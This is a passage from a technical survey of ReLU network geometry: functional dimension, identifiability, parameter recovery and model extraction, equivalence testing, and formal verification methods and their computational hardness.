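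In architectures where many settings reached full dimension, the estimated dimensions clustered around peaks about one width apart. Grigsby and colleagues consider this evidence against permanently inactive neurons as the explanation, because by their count each one lowers the dimension by twice the width. But a neuron in the last hidden layer of these networks has only one outgoing weight, so an inactive neuron there lowers the dimension by only the width plus one. Inactive neurons in that layer could therefore explain at least some of the peaks.

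### The maximum for an architecture

For a long time it wasn't clear which architectures reach the upper bound at any parameter setting. Earlier proofs covered networks whose layers never get wider and, in the 2023 paper, networks whose hidden layers are at least as wide as the input. Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, settled the question for almost all fully connected architectures. If the input and every hidden layer have width at least two, the functional dimension of the architecture is exactly

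number of parameters − number of hidden neurons.

Each hidden neuron has one bias, so this equals the number of weights plus the number of output biases. For the (2, 2, 1) example, it gives 6 + 1 = 7.

The proof constructs parameters that are identifiable, meaning that the function determines them up to reordering and rescaling. The first layer's boundaries are nearly parallel and cut a bounded polyhedron of inputs into slabs. The second layer's boundaries run close to a surface that crosses all the slabs. The construction then continues inside one of the resulting pieces for the third layer. Where boundaries from two layers cross, only the later layer's boundary bends, so the function determines the order of the layers.

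The crossings help only if they affect the output. Grillo and Montúfar point out that the 2023 construction does not appear to guarantee this, because all neurons of a later layer may be inactive near a crossing. They avoid the problem by keeping at least one neuron in every layer active throughout the polyhedron. Small changes to the parameters preserve these properties, so the identifiable parameters include an open set, which has positive volume.

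The theorem and the experiment are compatible because the theorem gives the maximum functional dimension over all parameter settings of an architecture, while the experiment estimated the functional dimension at individual random settings. At depth 6 and width 5, some settings reach the maximum, but only 1% of the random settings were found to do so. How much of the parameter space is identifiable remains an open question.

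### Full dimension without identifiability

Full functional dimension rules out continuous hidden symmetries near a parameter setting, but a distant setting may still compute the same function. The network y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) has seven parameters and functional dimension 5, the maximum for its architecture. Another setting of those parameters, y = 1 + ReLU(−x) − ReLU(1 − x), gives the same outputs. No reordering or positive rescaling connects the two settings, because each hidden neuron is active on opposite sides of its breakpoint in the two networks. Grillo and Montúfar note that such reversals leave the function unchanged only when the affected neurons' contributions cancel. Their conditions for generic parameters, which hold almost everywhere when all widths are at least two, exclude such cancellation.

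Grillo and Montúfar prove that a network can have continuous hidden symmetries even if it has no more neurons than it needs. They call a parameter setting minimal if no network with fewer neurons in some layer, and no more in any other, computes the same function. For networks with at least two hidden layers, every width at least two, and at least four neurons in the last hidden layer, they find an open set of minimal parameters with hidden symmetries.

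The construction gives two neurons in the last hidden layer only positive weights and biases. Their inputs are never negative, so both neurons are always active and their ReLUs do nothing. Let u1 and u2 be their pre-activations, and let the vectors v1 and v2 hold their outgoing weights. Together they contribute v1u1 + v2u2 to the output. For any small number t, this equals

v1(u1 + t·u2) + (v2 − t·v1)u2.

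We can therefore mix some of the second neuron into the first and adjust the outgoing weights to compensate. We can also mix the first into the second, which makes two hidden directions in addition to the two rescalings. An explanation that gives each of these neurons its own meaning would depend on an arbitrary choice between equivalent parameters.

We still need to show that neither neuron is superfluous. This family of functions has two fewer dimensions than the maximum for the architecture. Removing a neuron from a hidden layer lowers the maximum by the combined width of the two neighbouring layers, which is at least three. Smaller architectures therefore can't produce some functions in the family, and the parameters of those functions are minimal.

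### The neural tangent kernel

The neural tangent kernel is a standard tool for analysing training. For a network with one output, its entry for inputs x and x′ is the inner product of the corresponding rows of the Jacobian J. This entry measures how much a small gradient step that raises the output at x also changes the output at x′. For a batch, the entries form the matrix JJᵀ, which has the same rank as J, so the kernel's rank on the batch equals the batch functional dimension.

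For two inputs in the right wedge of the example, multiplying out the rows from the table gives

K(x, x′) = 4(x1x1′ + x2x2′) + 3.

For four or more such inputs, this matrix has rank at most 3, so it has a zero eigenvalue. Small parameter changes can't adjust the outputs at four points in the wedge independently, because the outputs must remain values of a single affine function.

Each step of gradient descent on a batch is a linear combination of the rows of J, so it lies in a subspace whose dimension is the batch functional dimension. For some networks with smooth activation functions, gradient descent provably finds a global minimum near its starting point if the kernel on the training data has no zero eigenvalue. Grigsby and colleagues leave open whether a similar result holds for ReLU networks.

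Many papers on the kernel study how large a network must be for the rank to equal the number of training examples with high probability. Grillo and Montúfar's theorem covers the opposite case, where the batch can be as large as necessary and the parameters limit the rank.

### Flat minima and generalization

A minimum of the training loss is flat if the loss barely changes when the parameters move away from it. Many researchers have suggested that networks at flat minima generalize better, meaning that they perform better on new data. Functional dimension gives one precise version of flatness. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues prove that, near almost every parameter setting, the settings with the same outputs on a batch form a smooth surface of dimension

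D − batch functional dimension.

The training loss depends only on the outputs, so it is constant on this surface. In the example with all data in the right wedge, the surface has 9 − 3 = 6 dimensions, of which two come from rescaling and four from changes to the function outside the wedge.

This version of flatness has an advantage over the usual ones, which measure how sharply the loss curves. Rescaling neurons can make a minimum look sharper or flatter without changing the function, but it doesn't change the rank of the Jacobian. However, a direction in which the loss rises very slowly adds as much to the rank as one in which it rises steeply, even though the first is nearly flat in practice.

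The connection between functional dimension and generalization is mostly conjecture. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick suggest that parameters with low functional dimension compute simpler functions, which are more likely to generalize. If training tends to find flat minima, it might also tend to find such functions. They present this as a possible partial explanation for the success of large networks and don't prove either step.

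One theorem does connect functional dimension to the fat-shattering dimension, a standard measure of capacity. For networks with one output, the fat-shattering dimension is the largest number of inputs at which a family of networks can produce every combination of high and low outputs. An output is high or low if it is at least a given margin above or below a threshold chosen for that input. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues prove that, for some positive margin, the family of all networks with parameters within a small distance of θ has a fat-shattering dimension at least as large as the functional dimension at θ.

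This theorem shows that high functional dimension implies a certain local capacity. A guarantee of good generalization would need an upper limit on capacity when functional dimension is low, which the theorem does not provide. The margin may also be so small that the different combinations of outputs are hard to tell apart in practice.

### Measurements during training

Bona-Pellissier and colleagues measured these ranks on MNIST, using 6,000 training images. They trained one network, with three hidden layers of 30 neurons each, for 3,000 epochs. It had 25,720 parameters and a highest possible rank of 25,630. It classified all training images correctly from epoch 120 on, but the rank on those images fell throughout training. The rank on test images also fell, but less steeply.

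They also estimated the full functional dimension with 20,000 random inputs. It fell from the maximum of 25,630 to 24,769 during training, a loss of 861 directions. A single first-layer neuron that never affects the output accounts for a loss of 784 + 30 = 814. In most of their other experiments, the rank on random inputs was still at or near the maximum after training. A finite sample gives only a lower bound on the dimension, so some of the 861 directions may not have been lost, but may belong to regions that the random inputs no longer reached.

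To explain the fall on the training data, they consider the set of all output combinations that a network can produce on a batch. If the targets lie outside this set, the best fit lies on its edge, and the pieces that make up the edge can have lower dimension. For example, a network with one input and one hidden neuron has rank 3 on the inputs 0, 1 and 2 when the neuron is active on exactly two neighbouring inputs, and a lower rank otherwise. Suppose the targets are 0, 1 and 0. The network can't produce this peak, because a single ReLU can't both rise and fall. The closest outputs it can produce, in squared error, are 0, ½, ½ and ½, ½, 0. In both cases the neuron is active on only one input, so the rank is 2.

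They offer this picture as an illustration and don't prove that training large networks follows it. The MNIST networks classify every training image correctly, but the targets are probabilities of exactly 0 and 1, which the output layer can only approach. Neurons that become inactive on all training images would also lower the rank, and the measured rank doesn't distinguish between these causes.

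A low rank needs careful interpretation in wider networks, because the number of images can limit it. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues varied the width of the three hidden layers from 1 to 85. From width 12 on, the networks made no training errors, while the test error continued to fall, from 10.1% to 5.8% at width 85. The rank on training images grew more and more slowly than the number of parameters, which they attribute to training. From width 65 on, however, part of the gap is unavoidable, because the 6,000 images with ten outputs each give only 60,000 rows, which caps the rank below the highest the architecture could reach.

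The images also limit the rank. If a pixel is black (zero) in every training image, the weights that connect it to the first layer have no effect on the outputs for those images. In the network of width 30, each such pixel removes 30 directions in which the function could change, regardless of training, and MNIST digits have wide black margins. When Bona-Pellissier and colleagues added strong random noise to the images, which makes most of these pixels vary, the rank on the training images after training came close to the maximum, and test error rose. They interpret the higher rank as a sign of a more complex task, but at least part of the increase comes from pixels that used to be constant.

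## Recovering parameters and testing whether two networks agree

The slope of a ReLU network's output can change only at a neuron's boundary, so someone who can't see the parameters can locate boundaries by choosing inputs and reading the outputs. For some networks, this is enough to work out all the weights and biases, up to reordering and rescaling of neurons. The same geometry helps decide whether two parameter settings compute the same function. Fast exact tests exist for networks with one hidden layer and for a restricted class with two, but no fast test can cover all networks unless P = NP.

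### From slope changes to weights

Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, give an algorithm that recovers a network layer by layer. It starts with the first layer:

1. Query the network along a long line segment and compare the slopes between consecutive points. Where two slopes differ, add points in between and repeat, which closes in on a point where the slope changes.
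2. Search many tiny segments around that point in the same way, and fit a hyperplane through the points they yield.
3. Check whether the slope also changes at distant points of this hyperplane. If it does, the hyperplane belongs to a first-layer neuron. Otherwise the boundary bends somewhere, so keep the point for a later layer.

For each later layer, the algorithm follows a remaining boundary along its flat piece to the nearest boundary of a known neuron, then fits the flat piece on the other side. The known neuron bends the boundary there, and the angle of the bend gives the weight between the two neurons. If the boundary bends before it reaches a known neuron's boundary, an unknown neuron in between must have caused the bend, so the algorithm sets this boundary aside until it works on a deeper layer.

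If the three-neuron example from the first section has other second-layer neurons besides h3, so that both first-layer lines are fully visible, the search finds the line x1 + x2 = 0. The equations 2x1 + 2x2 = 0 and −x1 − x2 = 0 describe the same line, so the boundary fixes the weights (1, 1) only up to a nonzero factor. A positive factor is an ordinary rescaling. A negative factor swaps the neuron's active and inactive sides, but the change in slope across the line is the same for both signs. From the lower left of the line to the upper right, the slope of ReLU(x1 + x2) changes from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and that of ReLU(−x1 − x2) changes from (−1, −1) to (0, 0), a difference of (1, 1) in both cases.

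The next layer determines the signs of h1 and h2. In the right wedge, the boundary of h3 is the vertical segment x1 = 1. The pre-activation of h3 has the form a·h1 + b·h2 + c. Its gradient is perpendicular to the boundary, so on this segment it is a multiple of (1, 0). Since h1 can contribute only multiples of (1, 1) and h2 only multiples of (1, −1), both must be active there, which fixes their signs. The gradient is then (a + b, a − b), which is a multiple of (1, 0) only if a = b. The boundary also passes through (1, 1), where h1 = 2 and h2 = 0, so c = −2a. This determines h3 up to the factor a.

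Rolnick and Körding prove that the algorithm recovers every hidden layer, for all parameters outside a set of volume zero, under two conditions. Every activation region must be a separate linear region, and the boundaries of any two neurons in consecutive layers must cross. The first condition would fail if h3 were the only neuron in the second layer, because the output would be constant wherever h3 is inactive. The line x1 + x2 = 0 would then be visible only from (1, −1) outward, and step 3 would reject it. If two boundaries never cross, which can be a sign of a hidden symmetry, the algorithm can't measure the weight between their neurons, but it still recovers the weights for the crossings it finds.

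### What researchers have recovered

In their experiments, Rolnick and Körding recovered the first layer of networks with two to four layers, and most of the second layer of small two-layer networks. They point out that adding noise to the outputs makes the method fail.

Cryptographers have since extended it. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) recover a network from its raw outputs without knowing its depth or widths. They guess a layer's width, attempt the recovery and raise the guess by one until a characteristic pattern appears, such as zeros at the end of the next layer's recovered weights once the guess is too high. The largest network in their main comparison classifies MNIST digits and has two hidden layers of 64 neurons each, with about 55,000 parameters. The faster of their two variants recovered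 it in 44 minutes with about 8 million queries, and they estimate that the copy's output error is at most about 10⁻⁸. VGG16, the image classifier that SplineCam sliced, has about 2,500 times as many parameters.

A service that returns only a label reveals much less. For example, labels can't reveal the scale of the class scores, because multiplying all the scores by the same positive number never changes the label. In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) looked for places where the decision boundary bends because it crosses a neuron's boundary. They knew the architecture and could query any input. From MNIST and FashionMNIST networks with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons, they recovered every neuron except those that were always or almost always inactive. The copies gave the same label as the originals on more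 than 98% of 100,000 random inputs.

Deeper layers remain hard to recover even with far more access. In *Extraction meets Distillation*, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) had access to gradients, hidden activations and the original parameters. In the deepest hidden layer of their largest synthetic architecture, they recovered no neurons with ReLU and 51 to 57 with leaky ReLU, which passes on a small fraction of negative values instead of zero.

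### Exact equality with one hidden layer

One can check whether two parameter settings are the same up to reordering and rescaling neurons by scaling every neuron's incoming weights to length 1 and comparing the layers in order. If the settings don't match, the two networks may still compute the same function.

Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, settles when this happens for networks with one hidden layer of any width, compared on all real inputs. Some causes are obvious: a neuron may have an outgoing weight of zero or a constant output, or two neurons may have proportional weights and biases, so that one could replace both. Ramakrishnan proves that only one other cause exists: the cancelling reversals from the previous section, which rest on the identity ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z. For example,

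ReLU(x1 + x2 − 2) + ReLU(−x1 − 1) + ReLU(−x2 − 1) − 6

equals

ReLU(−x1 − x2 + 2) + ReLU(x1 + 1) + ReLU(x2 + 1) − 10

for all inputs, and both are −6 at the origin. The cancellation requires the weight vectors (1, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) to add up to zero. For almost all parameters no such coincidence occurs, and only reordering and rescaling remain.

The same reasoning gives a simple test of whether two networks with one hidden layer agree. Subtracting one network from the other gives a single network with the neurons of both. At each boundary, we add up the slope changes of all neurons that share it. If every sum is zero, the difference has no bends and is therefore affine, and the networks agree if this affine function is zero. This last check is necessary because two networks can have the same bends and still differ. For example, reversing both neurons in y = h1 + h2 gives a network that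 computes y − 2x1, although the slope changes cancel at both lines.

### Two hidden layers

Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, classify the symmetries of networks with two hidden layers (their third layer is the output). The classification covers bottleneck networks, whose first hidden layer is no wider than the input, with generic parameters. Generic means that boundaries meet only in the expected dimensions and that products of weight matrices don't lose rank by coincidence, which holds for almost all parameters. If the first hidden layer has at least two neurons, such a network fails to be identifiable exactly when its second hidden layer has one of these sign patterns:

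- Some neuron has only negative weights and a negative bias, so it is never active.
- Some neuron has only positive weights and a positive bias, so it is always active.
- All neurons give a positive weight to the same first-layer neuron, and all their other weights and their biases are negative.

The neuron h3 = ReLU(h1 + h2 − 2) fits none of these patterns, so a generic network with the same signs is identifiable even if h3 is the only neuron in its second layer. Step 3 of Rolnick and Körding's algorithm fails in that case.

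In the last pattern, the second layer hides the boundary of one first-layer neuron, so this boundary can shift without changing the output. If the second layer has only one neuron, the boundary can even change direction. For example,

ReLU(ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2) − 1) = ReLU(ReLU(2x2) − ReLU(x2 − x1) − 1).

At (3, 2), both sides equal 3. The left network's first neuron depends on both inputs, while its counterpart on the right depends only on x2.

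These patterns are rare in wide layers. Gegenfurtner and colleagues' bounds imply that between 99.0% and 99.5% of the parameter space is identifiable when both hidden layers have ten neurons, compared with between 37.5% and 76.6% when both have two.

The classification gives a polynomial-time test for whether two generic parameter settings of the same bottleneck architecture compute the same function. The test first removes neurons that are never active and uses the signs to check for a hidden boundary. If there is none, the first layers must match up to reordering and rescaling. A generic first layer that is no wider than the input can produce every combination of non-negative outputs, so the remaining layers of the two networks must also agree on all non-negative inputs. The test checks this by comparing their boundaries there, the slope changes across those boundaries, and the affine map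 on one region. If there is a hidden boundary, the test matches the other first-layer neurons, accounts for reversals like the one above, and solves for a single number, the shift of the hidden boundary.

The bottleneck condition excludes many controllers. All eight networks in the comparison of Hyperlyve, RPM and Relucent have more first-layer neurons than inputs, but an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons each has the right shape.

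Without the bottleneck condition, testing whether two networks compute the same function is coNP-hard. Deciding whether a graph contains a certain group of mutually connected nodes is a known hard problem. For any graph in this problem, one can quickly build a network with two hidden layers that outputs zero everywhere exactly when the graph has no such group. A fast equality test would therefore solve the graph problem quickly. Equality testing is also coNP-hard for bottleneck networks whose parameters need not be generic. Gegenfurtner and colleagues expect it to stay hard for wider generic networks, but have not proved this.

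### Deeper networks

Deeper networks can't be tested for identifiability two layers at a time. Gegenfurtner and colleagues construct a network in which the first two hidden layers are identifiable together, and so are the second and third, but all three together are not. The second layer has only negative weights. Its inputs come from ReLUs and are never negative, so its outputs can't exceed its biases. The third layer's biases are large enough to keep its neurons always active on this limited range, so their weights can be mixed without changing the function. Without the first layer, the second layer could also receive negative inputs, so its outputs would have no upper limit and some would switch off the third layer's neurons.

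A classification exists for networks of any depth. Zhang and Bölcskei (2026), in *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic*, translate each network into a formula of a logic whose truth values range from 0 to 1. They prove that two non-degenerate networks agree on a box of inputs exactly when finitely many applications of the logic's axioms turn one formula into the other. The networks may have different widths and depths, so the theorem also applies to a network and a smaller version of it. For networks that agree, the theorem guarantees that a finite derivation exists, but not that it can be found quickly.

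The choice of box affects which parts of a network the axioms allow us to remove. In one of their examples, a branch computes ReLU(|x1 − x2| − 1). This is zero whenever both inputs lie between 0 and 1, so the axioms allow the branch to be removed on that box. But at (3, 0), which is outside the box, the branch outputs 2.

### Checking a compressed, updated or supplied model

Someone who compresses or updates a model usually has both sets of parameters, so they don't need to recover parameters, only to compare the networks. Exact equality is the right standard for changes that should preserve the function, such as removing neurons that are never active, but not for quantization, which stores weights with fewer digits. Quantization changes almost every weight slightly, so an exact test would report a difference without measuring its size. Even ordinary rounding can affect the result, because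 Ramakrishnan's published code treats two neurons' weights as proportional only if a computed difference is exactly zero. Compressed networks also tend to contain many zeros and repeated values, so they may not meet the bottleneck test's requirement that parameters be generic.

A more useful standard for compression is agreement within a tolerance, which means that the outputs differ by at most ε for every input in a stated set. The difference of two ReLU networks is also a ReLU network, so general verification algorithms can try to prove this bound. If the networks are classifiers, the bound guarantees that they assign the same label to any input in the set for which the original network's highest score exceeds its second-highest by more than 2ε. For an update that should change only some behaviour, the set can consist of the inputs for which the outputs should stay the same.

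Agreement on a dataset takes much less computation to test than agreement on every input, but it is a much weaker guarantee. Ito and colleagues define it as a probability. Two classifiers are ε-equivalent if they give the same label with probability at least 1 − ε for inputs from a given distribution. If two classifiers agree on 10,000 inputs drawn independently from that distribution, their rate of disagreement is below about 0.03% with 95% confidence, but this bound applies only to that distribution. Adding the neuron ReLU(x1 − 10) to a network leaves its output unchanged on every test input with x1 ≤ 10, but can change the output without limit as x1 grows beyond 10. Such a change could be an accident or a deliberate backdoor. Biswas and colleagues also stress that matching predictions don't identify a network's parameters, so a high rate of agreement doesn't show that a supplier delivered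 a particular set of parameters.

A customer with only remote access to a supplier's network could in principle recover the network and compare the copy with a reference. So far this is realistic only for small, fully connected networks. It also depends on the supplier's cooperation, because the methods assume that one fixed network answers every query precisely. A dishonest supplier could add noise or answer suspicious queries with a different model. To check a supplied model for hidden changes, the customer therefore needs access to its parameters and a way to confirm that the supplier runs the model with those parameters.

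## Proving a property: region by region, or by branch and bound

Because a ReLU network is affine on each activation region, a verifier can prove a property exactly by solving one linear program per region. Most current verifiers instead bound the output with simpler functions and split the problem only where the bound is too loose. Both approaches are sound (they never prove a false property) and complete (they settle every case given enough time). That time can be exponential, and results from complexity theory make it unlikely that any algorithm is fast on all networks.

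### One linear program per region

Suppose the inputs form a polyhedron P, such as a box of sensor readings, and the property consists of linear inequalities on the outputs. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, spell out the test. For each inequality v·y ≤ t and each region C with local affine map Ax + c, the verifier computes

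max v·(Ax + c) over all x that lie in both C and P.

The property holds exactly when none of these linear programs has a maximum above its limit t. If one does, any input that attains that maximum is a counterexample.

Many useful properties have this form. To show that a ten-class classifier keeps its label throughout P, a verifier must prove nine inequalities, one for each class that must score lower than the correct one. *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* extends the test to controllers. If a machine's next state depends linearly on its current state and on the network's command, the next state is also affine on each region. A verifier can then use the same linear programs to prove that the machine never leaves a safe set.

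Our example is the two-neuron network from the first section, with h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2) and y = h1 + h2. The property to prove is y ≤ 2.5 whenever x1 and x2 both lie between −1 and 1.

| Region | Output | Largest value in the box | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| right (11) | 2x1 | 2 | x1 = 1 |
| top (10) | x1 + x2 | 2 | (1, 1) |
| bottom (01) | x1 − x2 | 2 | (1, −1) |
| left (00) | 0 | 0 | everywhere |

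No value exceeds 2.5, so the property holds. The stricter property y ≤ 1.5 is false, with (1, 1) as a counterexample. The method works for any network whose regions a program can list, which excludes image classifiers.

### Interval bounds

The alternative that requires the least computation is to calculate a range for each neuron. If every input hⱼ to a neuron lies between known limits, the neuron's pre-activation is largest when each hⱼ with a positive weight is at its upper limit and each hⱼ with a negative weight is at its lower limit. The opposite choice gives the smallest value. ReLU then raises any negative limit to zero, and the calculation repeats for the next layer.

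In the example, both pre-activations range from −2 to 2, so both hidden neurons output between 0 and 2, and the upper bound on y is 4. This bound is correct but too loose to prove y ≤ 2.5. The calculation adds the maxima of h1 and h2, but no single input produces both, since h1 reaches 2 only at (1, 1) and h2 only at (1, −1). The error tends to grow in deeper networks because each layer's ranges are calculated from the loose ranges of the layer before.

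Intervals are still useful for finding stable neurons, which keep the same state for all inputs in the set. If x1 lies between 0.6 and 1 and x2 between −0.4 and 0.4, both pre-activations lie between 0.2 and 1.4, so both neurons are active and the network equals 2x1 on this box. Each stable neuron reduces the verifier's remaining work.

### The triangle relaxation

An unstable neuron has a pre-activation z that ranges from some l < 0 to some u > 0. On this range the graph of ReLU consists of two segments, from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and from there to (u, u). The smallest convex set that contains both is the triangle with these three corners. The inequalities

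h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

describe it. No convex description of the neuron can be tighter if it uses only the limits l and u, as Gokavarapu (2025), in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks*, explains. After replacing every unstable neuron by its triangle, a verifier can bound the output with a single linear program, however many regions the network has.

In the example, l = −2 and u = 2, so h ≤ z/2 + 1 for both neurons. Adding the two bounds gives

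y ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1 + (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3.

The result, 3, is better than 4 because x2 cancels. The relaxation accounts for both neurons depending on the same inputs, which interval bounds do not. But 3 is still more than 2.5, because at (1, 0) each triangle allows an output of 1.5, while each real neuron outputs 1.

This calculation needed only substitution, not linear programming, and linear bound propagation works the same way for large networks. It bounds each unstable neuron by one line above and one line below, then substitutes backwards until only the inputs remain. The resulting bound can be looser than the linear program's, but a graphics processor can compute it very quickly. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes α,β-CROWN, a verifier with this method at its core. For ReLU, h ≥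 αz is a valid lower bound for any α between 0 and 1, and α,β-CROWN adjusts parameters such as α by gradient ascent to tighten the final bound.

### Splitting on neurons

If the bound is too loose, branch and bound picks an unstable neuron and considers two cases. In one the neuron is active, so z ≥ 0 and h = z. In the other it is inactive, so z ≤ 0 and h = 0. Each case replaces the neuron's triangle with a single segment, and the verifier computes a new bound. For the example, the search runs as follows:

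| Subproblem | Upper bound on y | Largest value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| no neuron fixed | x1 + 2 | 3 | split on h1 |
| h1 inactive | (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 | 2 | proved |
| h1 active | 1.5x1 + 0.5x2 + 1 | 3 | split on h2 |
| h1 active, h2 active | 2x1 | 2 | proved |
| h1 active, h2 inactive | x1 + x2 | 2 | proved |

The case in which h1 is inactive covers the bottom and left wedges together. The relaxed bound is already good enough there, so the verifier doesn't need to split the case by whether h2 is active, and three final subproblems cover four regions.

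In a network this small, the search saves no work, because it computes five bounds instead of solving four linear programs. In a larger network, a subproblem with 20 undecided neurons can cover up to 2²⁰ activation patterns, about a million, and one sufficiently tight bound proves the property for all of them. In the worst case, the search has to fix every unstable neuron. Each subproblem is then a single region that a linear program solves exactly, so the search always ends with the right answer.

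Much of the work on verifiers aims to reach the final subproblems sooner. Each split adds an inequality such as x1 + x2 ≥ 0, and α,β-CROWN includes these inequalities in its bound propagation. In 2025 its developers added a method that cuts away parts of a subproblem where the property already holds. They report that this can more than halve both the problem size and the running time for networks used to prove a system's stability. NeuralSAT uses clause learning, a technique from logic solvers. When it finds that a combination of neuron states can't contain a violation, it records a rule that excludes that combination from the rest of the search.

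### Other ways to split

A verifier can also split the input box. In the example, cutting it at x1 = 0 and x1 = 0.5 narrows the neurons' ranges, and the triangle relaxation gives upper bounds on y of about 1.33, 1.8 and 2.4 on the three boxes, which proves y ≤ 2.5. Splitting into ever smaller boxes would never prove the true bound y ≤ 2, because the boundary of h2 passes through the corner (1, 1). h2 is therefore unstable in any box containing that corner, and its triangle always allows y to slightly exceed 2. Splitting on neurons proves y ≤ 2 with the same three subproblems as before. Input splitting works best with few inputs, since halving each of 784 pixel ranges would create 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes. PyRAT, another verifier in the competition, splits inputs for smaller networks and neurons for larger ones.

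The verifiers nnenum and NNV use star sets. A star set describes points by an affine function of a few variables, together with linear inequalities that the variables must satisfy. The input box is a star set with variables x1 and x2. A layer's weights and biases change only the affine function. At an unstable neuron, an exact analysis splits the star into an active and an inactive part. In the example, it ends with one star for each wedge. An approximate analysis keeps one star and adds a variable for the neuron's output, constrained by the triangle. NNV first tests sample inputs for violations, then tries increasingly tight approximations, and finally uses the exact method where possible. If a property fails, the exact method can describe all counterexamples. For the property y ≤ 1.5, the counterexamples in the right wedge are the inputs with x1 > 0.75.

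A mixed-integer program represents each unstable neuron's state by a variable δ that is 0 or 1:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ uδ, h ≤ z − l(1 − δ).

The constraints force h = 0 and z ≤ 0 when δ = 0, and h = z and z ≥ 0 when δ = 1, so they reproduce ReLU exactly if l and u are valid limits. If a faulty calculation gave u = 0.5 for both neurons in the example, the program would exclude the input (1, 0) and give a false proof that y ≤ 1.

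Solvers for such programs also use branch and bound, and get bounds by letting δ take any value between 0 and 1. Gokavarapu proves that this turns the constraints into exactly the triangle relaxation, so the solver starts from the same bound of 3. Tighter limits l and u make the triangles smaller. For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN combines a mixed-integer program with limits from its own bound propagation.

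### Finding a violation is NP-hard

All of these methods can take exponential time, and a reduction from 3-SAT shows why that is hard to avoid. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses such as "a or not b or c", and the problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause. 3-SAT is NP-complete, so a fast algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP, and P would equal NP.

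Give a network one input between 0 and 1 for each variable of the formula, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Two kinds of penalty reduce its output:

- The clause above costs ReLU(1 − a − (1 − b) − c) = ReLU(b − a − c). This is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true.
- Each input x costs x − ReLU(2x − 1), its distance from the nearer of 0 and 1, so intermediate values are not free.

Let y be minus the sum of all penalties. If some choice satisfies the formula, y = 0 there. Otherwise y ≤ −1 on the entire box, because rounding each input to the nearer of 0 and 1 gives a choice that makes some clause false, and that clause's penalty is then 1. Moving back to the original input can lower that penalty by at most the total distance moved, but the second kind of penalty adds at least that much.

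The property y ≤ −0.5 therefore holds exactly when no choice satisfies the formula, so a fast verifier for networks with only one hidden layer would also solve 3-SAT quickly. Stargalla and colleagues cite a proof that finding an input with a positive output is NP-complete for one hidden layer, even without biases. Froese and colleagues prove that even approximating a network's maximum within any constant factor is NP-hard.

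These are worst-case statements. A trained network may be much easier to verify than one that encodes a difficult formula, but no theorem establishes how much easier.

### Few inputs and many neurons

The construction above needs one input per variable of the formula, so its hard cases have many inputs. Many controllers have only a few. For a network with d inputs and L hidden layers of n neurons, Froese and colleagues show that a program can list all regions and solve their linear programs in time

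n^(Ld) × a polynomial in the size of the problem.

For fixed d and L, this bound is polynomial in the number of neurons, but its exponent grows with the number of inputs and with depth. The bound can be far too high. For the ACAS Xu network with five inputs and six layers of 50 neurons, n^(Ld) is about 10⁵¹, whereas Hyperlyve found 39,835 regions in the set it searched.

*Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* shows that a verifier can check two kinds of network in polynomial time when the number of inputs is fixed. One has a single hidden layer. The other, a two-level lattice network, takes the minimum of each of several groups of affine functions and then the maximum of these minima. If the network uses m distinct affine functions, there are at most m(m − 1)/2 hyperplanes where two of them are equal. In each region between these hyperplanes, the order of the functions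 is fixed, so the network is affine.

Rewriting a deep network as a lattice network doesn't make verification easy in general, because the new network can be far larger. The ten-layer sawtooth from an earlier section uses 20 neurons but has 1,024 different affine pieces, and a lattice network must represent all of them.

A better algorithm would keep the number of inputs, d, out of the exponent of the width, n. Its running time would be f(d), where f can be any function, times a polynomial in n whose degree doesn't depend on d. With five inputs, doubling the width multiplies n⁵ by 32 but 2ᵈn² by only 4. Problems with such algorithms are called fixed-parameter tractable. Testing whether a network with one hidden layer ever gives two different inputs the same output is fixed-parameter tractable. In 2025 it was still an open problem whether verification is too.

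Froese and colleagues show that deciding whether the output is ever positive is W[1]-hard, even with one hidden layer. Computer scientists widely believe that W[1]-hard problems are not fixed-parameter tractable, so this problem almost certainly isn't. With L hidden layers it is W[L]-hard, and the classes W[1], W[2] and so on are presumed to get harder as the number increases.

Their proof starts from the problem of finding a clique, a set of mutually connected nodes, that has one node of each colour in a graph with k colours. The network has k inputs, one per colour. Each node gets a number, chosen so that the sum of the numbers of two nodes from any two given colours identifies both nodes. If the nodes of one colour have the numbers 1 and 2 and those of another have 4 and 8, the possible sums are 5, 6, 9 and 10. Neurons that receive only the sum of two inputs can therefore detect the edges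 of the graph. The network's maximum is k + k(k − 1)/2 if the clique exists, and at least 1 lower otherwise. If a verifier's running time had an exponent that didn't grow with the number of inputs, it could be used to find these cliques in time whose exponent didn't grow with k.

Depth causes the same difficulty. Deciding whether a single-input network's output is ever positive is NP-hard if the number of layers is unlimited.

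### Counting is hard too

A region-by-region proof uses one linear program for each activation region in the input set, and counting regions exactly is #P-complete even for a network with one hidden layer.

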